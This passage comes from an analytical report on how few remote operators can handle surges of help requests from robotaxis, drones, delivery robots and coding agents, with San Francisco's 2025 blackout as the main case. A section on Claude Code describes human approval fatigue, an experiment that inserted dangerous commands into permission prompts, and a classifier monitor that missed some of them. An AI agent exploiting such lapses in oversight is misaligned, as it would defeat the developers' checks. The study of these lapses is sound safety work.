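| Blocks four cars and needs a yes or no | 5 | 30 seconds | 10 |
| Stands in a parking space | 0.5 | 15 seconds | 2 |

The score also puts quick questions ahead of slow ones when both are equally urgent, which gets more vehicles moving in the first few minutes.

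A vehicle may detect a bus behind it, but it usually has no information that an ambulance will need the street in three minutes. The city's dispatchers have that information, but on 20 December they were on hold on Waymo's hotline. Ranking emergency routes first would therefore work only if a message from the city automatically raised the rank of every vehicle on the affected street. One message could then help with several vehicles. When a Waymo vehicle in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting on 1 March 2026, firefighters reported up to five more Waymo vehicles in the emergency corridor within 20 minutes, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*.

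GSMinfo reports that police in Austin knock on the window of an empty robotaxi to make it contact support. It is unknown whether that call goes ahead of routine questions. GSMinfo also cites Missy Cummings's estimate that such a disruption takes about 20 minutes to resolve on average. Since the answer time is only about 30 seconds, this suggests that most of the delay comes before or after the operator looks at the scene.

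Strict ranking can leave the lowest-ranked vehicles waiting indefinitely, including one with a frightened passenger. The usual solution is to raise a request's rank the longer it waits. Companies would also have to avoid ranking requests by their own interests, such as by helping vehicles with paying passengers before an empty one that is blocking a tram.

Robotics researchers have studied the related problem of how a few people should divide their attention among many robots. In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Ryan Hoque and colleagues scored each robot by how uncertain its software was, how likely it was to fail and whether it was in a state that only a person could fix. In simulations with 100 robots, ranking by these scores achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as simpler rules. The robots also learned from the help they received, so choosing well which robot to help reduced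 later requests. In *IIFL* (2023), members of the same group studied helpers who solve the same task in different ways. This matters for a company that trains its software on operators' answers, because one operator may go left around a van and another right.

*Fleet-DAgger* ranks robots by how much difficulty each one is having. That works for robots at separate workstations, where a stuck robot reduces only its own output. On a street, the same ranking could put a highly uncertain vehicle standing harmlessly at the kerb ahead of one that is blocking a fire station and needs only an operator's approval to move.

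### What to do when no answer comes

A company can also limit how long a vehicle waits for an operator. When the time runs out, the vehicle takes a default action that engineers chose. At a dark traffic light, for example, it might treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross once it is clear.

On an ordinary evening, a two-minute limit would practically never apply, since even the requests that have to queue wait only about 9 seconds. In the invented blackout it makes a large difference. The table assumes that the default gets the vehicle moving again, and that operators take requests in order of arrival:

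| Time limit | Vehicles waiting | Share of questions that get no answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 0% |
| 5 minutes | About 360 | 72% |
| 2 minutes | About 200 | 80% |
| 30 seconds | About 60 | 84% |

A large share of requests go unanswered even with a long time limit, because the operators can answer only 20 a minute. Shortening the limit from five minutes to 30 seconds removes 300 vehicles from the queue and barely increases the share of decisions made unaided. If the default action is safe, there is little reason for a vehicle to wait long before taking it.

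With a two-minute limit, operators who answer requests in order of arrival keep reaching ones that are about to expire. Taking the newest request first would give some vehicles an immediate answer and reduce the number waiting to about 170. The older requests will expire anyway, though skipping them seems unfair.

A default works only if it is safe, and the right one depends on the question. If a vehicle has asked whether a school bus has its stop arm out, waiting two minutes gives it no evidence that the arm is in, so it should stay where it is. At a dark signal with no police officer, the law expects human drivers to cross slowly when the way is clear. In front of an unfamiliar obstacle, the best default may be to reverse or pull over.

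Waymo's recalls show how a stopped vehicle can start again too soon. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up buses, and some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus set off before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. In the crash of 8 May, a vehicle moved off because it could no longer see the officer who had stopped it. Neither case is reported to have involved a time limit, but a badly chosen limit would cause the same kind of error. Letting vehicles cross when time runs out prevents a traffic jam but adds some risk of a crash. A company that does this should know how large that risk is before a blackout, when its vehicles would cross this way hundreds of times in an evening.

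Parking by default avoids this risk if the vehicle has somewhere to park. It also takes the vehicle out of service, so it stops sending requests.

### Taking vehicles off the road in time

In the invented blackout, ten operators can handle about 100 vehicles with an average wait of less than 10 seconds, but they reach saturation at 120. A company that relied only on shrinking the fleet would therefore have to park seven of every eight vehicles.

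A company can park far fewer vehicles if it also reduces requests. Parking half the fleet leaves 270 vehicles waiting, and eliminating three-quarters of the requests leaves 310. A company that does both has 400 vehicles that each send a request every 24 minutes, or about 17 requests a minute, which the ten operators can handle with waits of less than 10 seconds. Measures that are inadequate separately can be enough together because the queue disappears once requests arrive more slowly than the operators can answer them.

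Refusing new trips is the easiest step, but the vehicles still have to get off the street. Sending all 800 to a depot 12 minutes away would keep the ten operators busy for 80 minutes. If each vehicle instead parks within three minutes, the operators need 20 minutes to handle the 400 requests the fleet sends on the way.

The parked vehicles can then return in waves. With 100 on the move at any time, all 800 are back in about 96 minutes. That is 16 minutes longer than if they all set off together, but most of them spend the time parked instead of waiting at dark traffic signals. A blackout at rush hour, when the kerbs are full, would make this harder.

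Waymo did something similar on 20 December, when it directed vehicles to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves. That evening its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, texted the mayor that with so much congestion, pulling over "may be best at times", according to Mass Transit. But a widely shared video from 14th and Folsom Streets showed robotaxis sitting outside a Waymo depot with their lights blinking, so a recall can move the jam to the depot gate if too many vehicles arrive at once.

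Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 PM, after a fire engine and an ambulance had already encountered blocked streets. It would have been better to start taking vehicles off the road soon after 5 PM, when the requests jumped. But vehicles that leave during a surge need answers from operators who are already behind.

Given what Waymo knew, about 3 PM looks like the best time to have stopped. The outage was close to its peak, the company had started recalling vehicles because its own sites had no power, and its vehicles were still crossing dark signals without much help. Almost two hours of daylight also remained. Waymo could have stopped taking new trips in the area without power and let the fleet there shrink as passengers reached their destinations. If 800 vehicles had each earned $30 an hour, the figure invented earlier, stopping them all at 3 PM instead of 5:55 PM would have cost $70,000.

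The argument against stopping so early is that the operators were keeping up, PG&E had given optimistic estimates of when power would return, and people needed transport because the outage had also disrupted some subway stations and halted trains under the bay for a time. Stopping service at every power cut would also make a company unreliable. Waymo could have settled this by estimating how many operators it would need if its vehicles in the dark area began to request help often. It should have had a rough figure for requests per dark junction from earlier, smaller outages. If the estimate far exceeded the number of operators on duty, Waymo should have reduced the fleet even though nobody was waiting yet.

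### The fixes in later emergencies

The alert and the region marks are meant for dark traffic signals, but the two large disruptions in San Francisco since then had other causes. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the disruption on 4 July 2026 came from congestion after the fireworks, and that vehicles with empty batteries blocked traffic for hours. Waymo could have thinned out its fleet beforehand without new technology. According to GSMinfo, the mayor's office now keeps robotaxis away from large events with geofences, digital boundaries that vehicles may not cross. This prevents the requests that vehicles would have sent from those areas.

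The flood of 18 November is a better test of reducing the fleet early because, according to The Machine Record, Waymo said it had withdrawn some vehicles before the pause. Some still got into trouble first. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one that stopped in a flooded crosswalk, forcing other drivers around it, and another that idled in the road and told its passenger to stay inside. Press reports mention only a few such vehicles, compared with the hundreds of stops in December 2025. That is encouraging, but nobody has published how many vehicles were on the road that morning or how many requested help. A flood also closes only some streets, while a blackout affects nearly every large junction in a district.

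The only evidence for the dark-signal fixes is Waymo's own account. The company could support it by publishing the number of requests per 100 dark signals crossed, before and after the update. Even a small neighbourhood power cut would provide enough crossings for a first comparison.

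## Drones, delivery robots and software agents that wait for approval

Like robotaxis, delivery drones and pavement robots depend on a few remote supervisors. Software agents, which are AI programs that write software, ask a developer for permission or wait for someone to check their work. All of these systems can produce questions faster than people can answer them, but the harm from a late answer varies a lot. Most entries outside the robotaxi column of this table are judgements rather than measurements.

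| | Robotaxi | Delivery drone | Delivery robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is waiting safe? | Usually for the passengers, but the vehicle may block a street | Yes on the ground, but in the air only while the battery lasts | Yes on a wide pavement, no in the middle of a crossing | Yes, though the work stops |
| How long does an answer take? | About 10 to 60 seconds | Seconds, if the pilot only picks a command | Probably about as long as for a robotaxi | Seconds for a command, up to days for a code review |
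| What makes requests come together? | Blackouts and floods | Storms and closed airspace | A shared routing error | Agents that finish overnight, or a company-wide push to use AI |
| When is an answer too late? | Once the traffic has changed | Within seconds if another aircraft is close | Once the walk signal ends | Often not for hours or days |

### How many drones one pilot supervises

Wing, Waymo's sister company at Alphabet, has approval in Australia for one pilot to oversee up to 50 drones in the air at a time, according to Warwick's *Australia Leads Wing’s Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*. Zipline (2026), which delivers by drone in Africa, Japan and the United States, lists one pilot per 100 aircraft among its key approvals on a slide about its American launches. By comparison, Waymo has about 20 vehicles in service per operator.

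Both drone figures are legal ceilings, and the companies may operate well below them. Zipline makes about 3,000 deliveries a day. If we assume, purely for illustration, that each flight lasts half an hour, about 60 aircraft are in the air on average, or 125 if all the deliveries fall within 12 hours. Those aircraft are spread over several countries, so few pilots could be overseeing 100 at once. Zipline's claim of more than 2.3 million flights without an injury is therefore good evidence that its aircraft are safe, but weak evidence that one person can oversee 100 of them.

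The ceilings will matter more if the industry grows as planned. Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026) reports that Amazon wants to reach nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of 2026, and that Uber, an investor in Zipline, is aiming for a million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029. With 15-minute flights, a million deliveries a day would keep an average of about 10,400 drones in the air, which 104 pilots could supervise if each handled 100.

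Such ratios are possible only because the drones rarely need a pilot's input. When Wing opened its first American remote operations centres, it wrote that individual flights need no human interaction. The system plans the routes, checks the aircraft and flags problems, while the pilots oversee whole service areas. By contrast, the Navy personnel who had trouble with 16 simulated missiles had to redirect each one themselves.

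### When a storm reaches the whole fleet

Bad weather can disrupt many drones in a fleet at once, much as a blackout disrupts robotaxis. Drones that haven't taken off can wait on their docks, which only makes the parcels late, but those already in the air have to land somewhere before their batteries run out.

A storm moving at 30 mph would cover the 10-mile radius of Zipline's short-range service in 20 minutes. If one pilot has 100 drones in the air there and needs 30 seconds to decide about each, the last drone waits 50 minutes for a decision. To finish within 20 minutes, the pilot would have to make a decision every 12 seconds, and some drones would still meet the storm before the pilot finished.

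So the pilot can't handle the drones one at a time. The company needs either a single command that recalls all of them or a default that each drone follows by itself, such as returning to its dock or landing at a site chosen in advance. Recalling drones also takes less time than recalling robotaxis, because drone flights are short and no drone gets stuck behind another at a junction. The docks may become the bottleneck instead. If a site can take in one drone every 30 seconds, 100 drones need 50 minutes, as long as the pilot would need to handle them one at a time.

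There is even less time to respond when another aircraft is nearby. A drone at 60 mph and a small plane at 120 mph, flying straight at each other, close a one-mile gap in 20 seconds. A remote pilot who first has to notice the alert and look at the scene would probably be too late, so the drone has to avoid the plane without waiting for approval.

### The American rules for flights out of sight

In the United States, most commercial drones may not leave the pilot's sight without an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Delivery companies need both an air carrier certificate and an exemption or waiver, according to *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

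The FAA wants to replace this case-by-case system with a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight. It published a proposal on 7 August 2025. An order from President Trump set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule. In June, DroneXL (2026) reported that the deadline had been missed and blamed a dispute over whether a crewed plane or a drone must give way at low altitude. Congress had set a separate deadline of 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that four days before that date, the rule was still under White House review, which had begun on 10 July.

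The proposal sets no general limit on drones per person. The FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. At companies with larger or riskier operations, "flight coordinators" would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. They wouldn't need a pilot's certificate. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups objected because coordinators would give high-level commands through the automated system and could not fly a drone by hand.

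This restriction probably does little harm during a surge of requests, because flying one drone by hand occupies a coordinator completely, while a high-level command takes seconds and may work for many drones at once. The objection is stronger when a single drone has a fault that its software can't handle.

A limit on drones per pilot also limits how many drones can need the same pilot at once during a surge. For Wing in Australia, that limit is 50. Robotaxi companies in the United States have no such cap. But a drone company can't raise its ratio quickly, because CASA, Australia's regulator, takes several months to assess an application to fly several drones per pilot, according to its *Flying multiple drones at once*.

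### Delivery robots on the pavement

Delivery robots are slow and light enough that stopping is nearly always the right response when a robot can't tell what to do. *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (McClure, 2026) describes how companies have moved from constant remote driving to having supervisors step in when a robot needs them. McClure doesn't say how many robots each supervisor handles, and without that number we can't tell how close these companies are to saturation.

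On Monday 31 August 2026, Coco delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco said a deployment error had caused several robots to reroute at once as they left their station for the day. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reported that about a dozen robots were involved, in Lincoln Park. A resident who filmed them told CBS News that they seemed to have nowhere to go. Coco said its team noticed quickly and the robots were working again within minutes.

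This was a small case of correlated demand, though it isn't known whether the robots requested help. If one supervisor had spent 30 seconds on each of 12 robots, clearing them would have taken six minutes, which fits Coco's account. Correcting the shared route would also have taken minutes, so that explanation fits too. The incident resembles the central fault in Wuhan more than the shortage of operators in San Francisco.

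A stopped robot can still cause trouble. In Hollywood, two robots that apparently belonged to Serve Robotics met face to face beside police and paramedics attending to a man in distress. According to Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*, one backed away after half a minute. The other stood less than a foot from the group until the man left on a stretcher about three minutes later, when advice on getting past the group would no longer have helped.

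Late answers are a bigger problem at street crossings. If a walk signal lasts 15 seconds and an operator takes 20 seconds to answer, a robot that asks when the signal appears will always get permission after it has changed. Asking again at the next signal produces the same result and doubles the operator's work. The robot should ask a question whose answer will stay valid, such as whether the crossing is usable, and then decide for itself when to cross.

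### Approving an agent's commands

A software agent can wait longer than any of these machines. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Under its original default settings, it asked for approval each time it wrote to a file or ran a command, so a developer could not start a long task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges.

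An unanswered prompt delays a developer's work, which is less serious than a stopped vehicle blocking an ambulance. But developers can quickly end the wait by pressing "approve". In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything, but they may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

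An experiment in the same post is better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

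The decline may be smaller than it looks. People who approve quickly get through more prompts, so careless testers may be overrepresented among those who had seen 50. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes could not damage anything they cared about. Anthropic published the results to support a product change that lets an automated classifier approve or block commands instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

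The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so keeping the human check as a second layer would have added little in this test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The ordinary capacity formula does not account for this problem. Suppose an agent asks for permission every three minutes and each answer takes ten seconds. The fan-out is then 180 ÷ 10 + 1 = 19 agents per developer. The developer reaches 50 prompts after two and a half hours with one agent, but after about eight minutes with 19. If fatigue depends on the number of prompts, the developer is a poor reviewer almost from the start, even though no agent waits long.

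Anthropic found that developers were already starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. In *Running auto mode in production*, one engineer describes running three or four agents in parallel with the classifier on, but going back to individual approval for work that affects other teams. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it is similar to the rule that a vehicle should ask only when an error would do more harm than the wait.

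### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Developers also check finished work. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before they are added. AI tools make pull requests much faster to write, but somebody still has to read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. They roughly reached that target in the tenth month. The company supplied the data, but none of its employees took part in the analysis.

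The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

The percentages hide something about capacity that absolute numbers show. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had 310 at the end:

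| What a human reviewer did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

(This assumes that the percentages and the volumes refer to the same months.) Reviews with comments grew by two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. He and colleagues also found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Each person seems to have a nearly fixed capacity for careful review, and almost all the extra work bypassed careful review.

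A reviewer who approves code without commenting may still have read it and found nothing to criticise, or an automated reviewer may already have pointed out the problems. The quality measures also don't show a collapse. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and the gradual deterioration of a program.

A modest queue formed. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones, and reviews with comments never returned to their earlier speed. The company's headline metric, the number of merged pull requests, did not reflect these delays.

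Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though it comes mainly from a few very active contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. For contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the paper's methods detected any AI use, so AI can't fully explain why it is so low.

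*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. One would expect the opposite if reviewers were spending their limited time on the riskiest changes.

Another difference from a blackout is that the surge in code review doesn't end. Vehicles drive on once power returns, but the company that He and colleagues studied still had its extra pull requests the next month. Reviewers can also face shorter surges on top of this. Nuro, for example, runs software agents overnight, so a whole night's finished pull requests are waiting for reviewers by morning.

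### Saturation without a queue

In the robotaxi calculations, the time to answer each request was fixed, so excess requests formed a queue. A reviewer can also spend less time on each request. Suppose a developer has an hour a day for reviews, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Four pull requests a day fill the hour. If eight arrive each day and the developer keeps reviewing carefully, 40 are waiting after ten working days. If the developer instead spends seven and a half minutes on each, no backlog forms.

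Hasty reviews let more errors through. Suppose one pull request in 20 has a serious error, and a careful review finds 60% of these errors while a hasty one finds 20%. A developer who switches to hasty reviews and doubles their speed goes from missing one error every 12 or 13 days to missing one every three. A manager who watches only the queue will see the faster reviews but not the extra missed errors.

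Researchers have measured only parts of this explanation. Anthropic's experiment measured wrong approvals, but without the pressure of a backlog. Its testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, which could be due to habit or boredom. The study by He and colleagues measured rising load and thinner reviews, but not how many errors reviewers missed. A plausible conjecture connecting the two findings is that a growing queue makes people approve requests without reading them, which lets more serious errors through. Testing it would require recording how many requests were waiting each time a reviewer missed a known error.

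Remote vehicle operators can also approve proposals too hastily. Participants in Colley and colleagues' study mostly left vehicles standing instead, but a yes-or-no confirmation request is more like a permission prompt than their task was. The operator can clear it with one click, and most proposals are probably fine. An operator who sees hundreds of correct proposals about dark junctions may start to approve them by reflex.

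Hasty approval would clear the stopped cars from the street, but it would also put some vehicles into junctions they should not have entered. The 1,593 long stops in San Francisco are evidence that hasty approval didn't absorb the whole surge, but they don't show how carefully the operators looked before they answered.

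## Testing, disclosing and regulating operator capacity

Before a blackout happens, a company can find out how many requests its operators can handle by sending them a simulated surge, timing the answers and checking whether they are right. California's rules for driverless vehicles now limit how long a company may take to answer a call from the emergency services, but they apparently set no limit for answering requests from the vehicles.

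### Why vehicles per operator says little

Outsiders usually judge a company's staffing by its number of vehicles per operator, because they rarely have anything else to go on. Suppose three companies each have 800 vehicles and 20 operators, so 40 vehicles per operator, and each goes through the same blackout (all figures invented):

| Company | Driving time per request | Answer time | Vehicles waiting | Mean wait |
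|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 minutes | 30 seconds | 540 | 13.5 minutes |
| B | 24 minutes | 30 seconds | About 1 | About 2 seconds |
| C | 24 minutes | 2 minutes | 540 | 54 minutes |

Company B has no jam because its vehicles cross most dark junctions without help. Company C's vehicles need help just as rarely, but its operators have to draw a path each time. A regulator who required one operator for every 40 vehicles would pass all three companies. The ratio also doesn't account for where vehicles stop while they wait, which matters more to a bus driver than how many are waiting.

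### What to measure instead

The 95th-percentile wait is the time within which 95% of requests get an answer. It should run from when the vehicle sends the request to when the answer reaches it, so that it includes the queue and the network delay. A daily figure can hide long delays. If a company handles 10,000 requests in a day and 400 of them wait half an hour during one bad hour, the daily figure can still be low because those 400 are only 4% of the total. Calculating the figure for each 15-minute period would reveal the delays.

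The figure also has to include requests still waiting for an answer. Ten minutes into the hypothetical blackout described earlier, with ten operators for 800 vehicles, the operators have answered 200 requests, 95% of which waited less than 8 minutes. But a vehicle that requests help at that moment will wait about 27 minutes.

The share of the fleet stopped for more than 120 seconds is a better guide to what happens on the street. This share is the number of vehicles that, at a given moment, have been stopped that long waiting for help, divided by the number in service in the area. The company should report the peak share and count vehicles in traffic lanes separately from those at the kerb. Waymo's 1,593 stops can't be converted into this share because they don't show how many vehicles were stopped at the same time.

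The time to clear the backlog runs from the end of the cause, such as the return of power, until waits are back to normal. For the invented fleet, the three measures come out like this:

| Measure | 10 operators | 70 operators |
|---|---|---|
| 95th-percentile wait once the queue has settled | About 36 minutes | About 4 seconds |
| Share of the fleet stopped for more than 120 seconds | 79% | Practically none |
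| Time to clear the backlog | 58 minutes | No backlog |

Hotline pick-up time needs to be measured separately, since a company may respond quickly to its vehicles but slowly to dispatchers. The measured time should end when the caller reaches a person who can see the vehicle's situation and act on it, not when a recorded greeting plays.

### Replaying a past surge

Waymo presumably has a record of every request from 20 December 2025, with the video that the operators saw. It could replay these requests on the real tools, without a connection to any vehicle. To keep live vehicles safe, the test should use off-duty staff, in the same numbers and with the same certificates as the operators who normally work at that hour on a Saturday. At the invented wage of $35 an hour, a three-hour test with 70 operators costs about $7,400.

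Replaying the old requests at their original times would overstate the operators' capacity. When operators are slow, most vehicles stand still and send nothing, so the record contains fewer requests than a faster team would have received. Suppose the fleet with ten operators records the requests from its blackout and later replays them to 20 operators. The 20 would clear the initial burst in about 34 minutes and then be busy only half the time, so they would appear to pass. In a real blackout, 540 vehicles would still be waiting, because each vehicle that got an answer would drive to the next dark signal and ask again. The test therefore has to simulate the vehicles, with each new request depending on when the operator answered the previous one.

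A replay can also measure mistakes. Reviewers can decide the right answer to each request beforehand, then see whether operators make more errors as the queue grows. That would show whether a team is keeping up by approving requests without checking them properly.

### A drill with the city

A replay leaves out dispatchers, firefighters and tow trucks. In a joint drill, several dispatchers could call the hotline at once while the company's operators handle a simulated surge. The city could order vehicles out of a few blocks and time how long the last one takes to leave. A fire crew wearing gloves could try to move a parked vehicle.

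The drill should include several vehicles at one scene. SFMTA describes an overturned car where firefighters found as many as five or six driverless vehicles lined up nearby. The crew couldn't quickly tell from outside whether each vehicle would stay put, so they built barriers to protect themselves and their patients. If one firefighter needs a minute on the phone to confirm that a vehicle will stay still, confirming all six would take that firefighter six minutes.

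Drills take up city staff time, and a company that knows the date can put its best people on shift. A city could also call the hotline unannounced every few weeks, which would take little effort. San Francisco in effect got such a test on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers could not get an effective response, but it still had no working hotline by December.

### A regional outage that also removes operators

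The hardest test combines a surge in requests for operators with the loss of some of the resources needed to handle them. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, damage mobile networks and close an operator centre at the same time.

Suppose the invented fleet has 20 operators, ten at each of two centres. The effects multiply:

| What fails besides the traffic signals | Answers per minute | Vehicles waiting | Mean wait |
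|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 540 | 13.5 minutes |
| Poor video slows answers from 30 to 45 seconds | 27 | 620 | 23 minutes |
| One centre closes | 20 | 670 | 33.5 minutes |
| Both | 13 | 710 | 53 minutes |

Waymo told Senator Markey that its four centres are "geographically redundant", according to Futurism. If one centre failed during a surge, the other three would need enough spare capacity to cover its work. Waymo could test this by simulating a blackout with one centre offline.

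These tests cover only events that someone thought of. A fleet that passes a simulated blackout may still do badly in a flood, so a regulator would learn more by choosing the scenario than by letting the company choose it.

### California's rules on emergency calls

California's legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024 in response to concerns from public safety officials in San Francisco. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing on 8 June, the law requires companies to maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. It also lets these officials direct companies to keep vehicles out of an area by sending an emergency geofencing message.

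The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the vehicles, included these duties in a larger set of rules that it adopted on 28 April 2026. It had published the formal proposal a year earlier. A round of public comment on the revised text closed on 18 December 2025, two days before the blackout, and another followed in January and February.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company running driverless cars must certify that:

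- staff who know the vehicle's situation pick up emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds
- an official next to the vehicle can reach such staff through its voice link within 30 seconds
- the staff can immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it or make it move as the official directs
- the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a geofencing message.

The 30-second rule would have greatly reduced the time dispatchers spent on hold in San Francisco. Their 31 calls took 156 minutes, mostly on hold. If staff had answered every call within 30 seconds, the dispatchers would have waited at most 15.5 minutes in total. When staff answer quickly, the dispatcher can find out whether to send the ambulance down another street, though answering the call doesn't move the vehicle.

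The geofencing rule sets no deadline for vehicles to leave a closed area. California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), states that vehicles already inside must exit, but the two-minute limit in the adopted text applies only to sending the direction. An earlier draft was stricter, prohibiting vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that closed it allowed them back. The department changed this after commenters objected that it went beyond AB 1777, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

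A vehicle waiting for an operator at a junction where the traffic lights are out may be unable to follow a direction to clear the area. Clearing an area can also add to the queue. If 200 vehicles each need six minutes to leave, and each sends one request on the way, ten operators taking 30 seconds per request need ten minutes to answer them, on top of the time for requests already waiting.

The department can now also respond to failures in smaller steps. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's vehicles repeatedly caused trouble in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now order a smaller fleet, a smaller area or shorter hours, and lift the restriction once the company submits data showing that it has fixed the problem. The department could base such limits on capacity tests. If a company could handle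 a surge from 300 vehicles but not from 800, the department could limit the fleet in that city until a new test showed that the company could handle more.

### What the rules require for vehicles' own requests

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the rules on remote operators, and the deployment rules extend them to commercial services. The version published in January 2026 requires a company to describe how it assigns requests and its "process for determining how many agents are required to be available" at a given time. The department's statement of reasons lists several changes to this section since the first proposal in April 2025, but none to the staffing requirement.

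A company must explain how it decides on the number of operators, but the section on remote assistance sets no minimum number, ratio or maximum wait. A company could therefore comply by describing a method that provides enough operators only on ordinary evenings.

The department does ask for some relevant information in the safety case, the structured argument and evidence a company must submit to show that its vehicles are safe enough. The company has to describe what triggers a request for help, the response times, the average and maximum network delay, and how it tests its incident plans, for example through simulations or dry runs. The department may consult outside experts on the safety case, and they could ask how response times change when 500 vehicles request help at once. But the requirement to describe response times sets no limit on them, and the rules don't require the company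 to simulate a surge in requests.

The rules require a redundant communications network and a description of what the vehicle does if the connection fails or degrades. They don't cover the case where the connection works but no remote operator is free to answer.

This imbalance gives a company short of staff in a blackout a legal reason to move operators from the vehicles' queue to the hotline, which could lengthen the vehicles' waits. If the invented fleet moved two of its ten operators, the number of waiting vehicles would rise from 670 to about 696 and the mean wait from 33.5 to 43.5 minutes. More vehicles would then block streets for longer, giving dispatchers more reason to call.

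The department dropped its proposal to issue each remote assistant a permit, reasoning that assistants don't drive and that permits would be a burden in a job with high turnover. Assistants still need training, a certificate for each type of request and a valid driving licence. The department confirmed to the Assembly committee that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo's centres in the Philippines can continue.

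### Which stops companies must report

Companies must also report "vehicle immobilizations" to the DMV. The report gives the length of the stop in minutes, whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's vehicles were immobilized at the same time. This is an improvement because the department previously learned of such stops from social media and the news.

But the definition excludes most long stops. A stop counts only if it is in an active traffic lane and ends with someone retrieving the vehicle or driving it, on the spot or remotely. If a vehicle waits 40 minutes for an operator's answer and then drives on by itself, the company doesn't have to report it as an immobilisation. More than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 long stops in San Francisco ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, so at most about 64 would have counted. The number is probably lower,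 because some of the vehicles that Waymo retrieved were parked out of the way.

The Assembly's paper uses the San Francisco blackout as an example of immobilisation, so legislators may expect these reports to cover more than they do. An earlier draft counted vehicles that needed "manual intervention", which could have included an operator's answer. After stakeholders commented, the department specified that a person has to drive the vehicle for it to count.

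The utilities commission's data on stoppage events is closer to what a regulator needs for measuring operator capacity, because it includes long stops after which the vehicle drives on. But Waymo treats its routine figures as confidential.

### The refusal to disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their operators help vehicles. Waymo called its figure a trade secret. A competitor could presumably use it to estimate how good Waymo's software is and how much its staff cost per trip.

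The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that companies making bold claims about safety and autonomy should tell the public how often their vehicles need remote help, because vehicles that need it often are less autonomous than advertised. It finds Tesla's failure to disclose this especially worrying because Tesla's operators can also drive the car remotely and the company has a history of misleading customers about what its software can do.

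The demand for openness is right, but the number of requests is a poor measure of autonomy. A request for confirmation counts the same as one from a vehicle that is stuck. Publishing the rate could also push companies to make their vehicles send fewer requests, including in front of school buses. California used to require companies to report a similar figure, every disengagement during testing. The DMV has now abolished those reports because they mixed routine and precautionary cases with real failures. The industry had also opposed expanding them.

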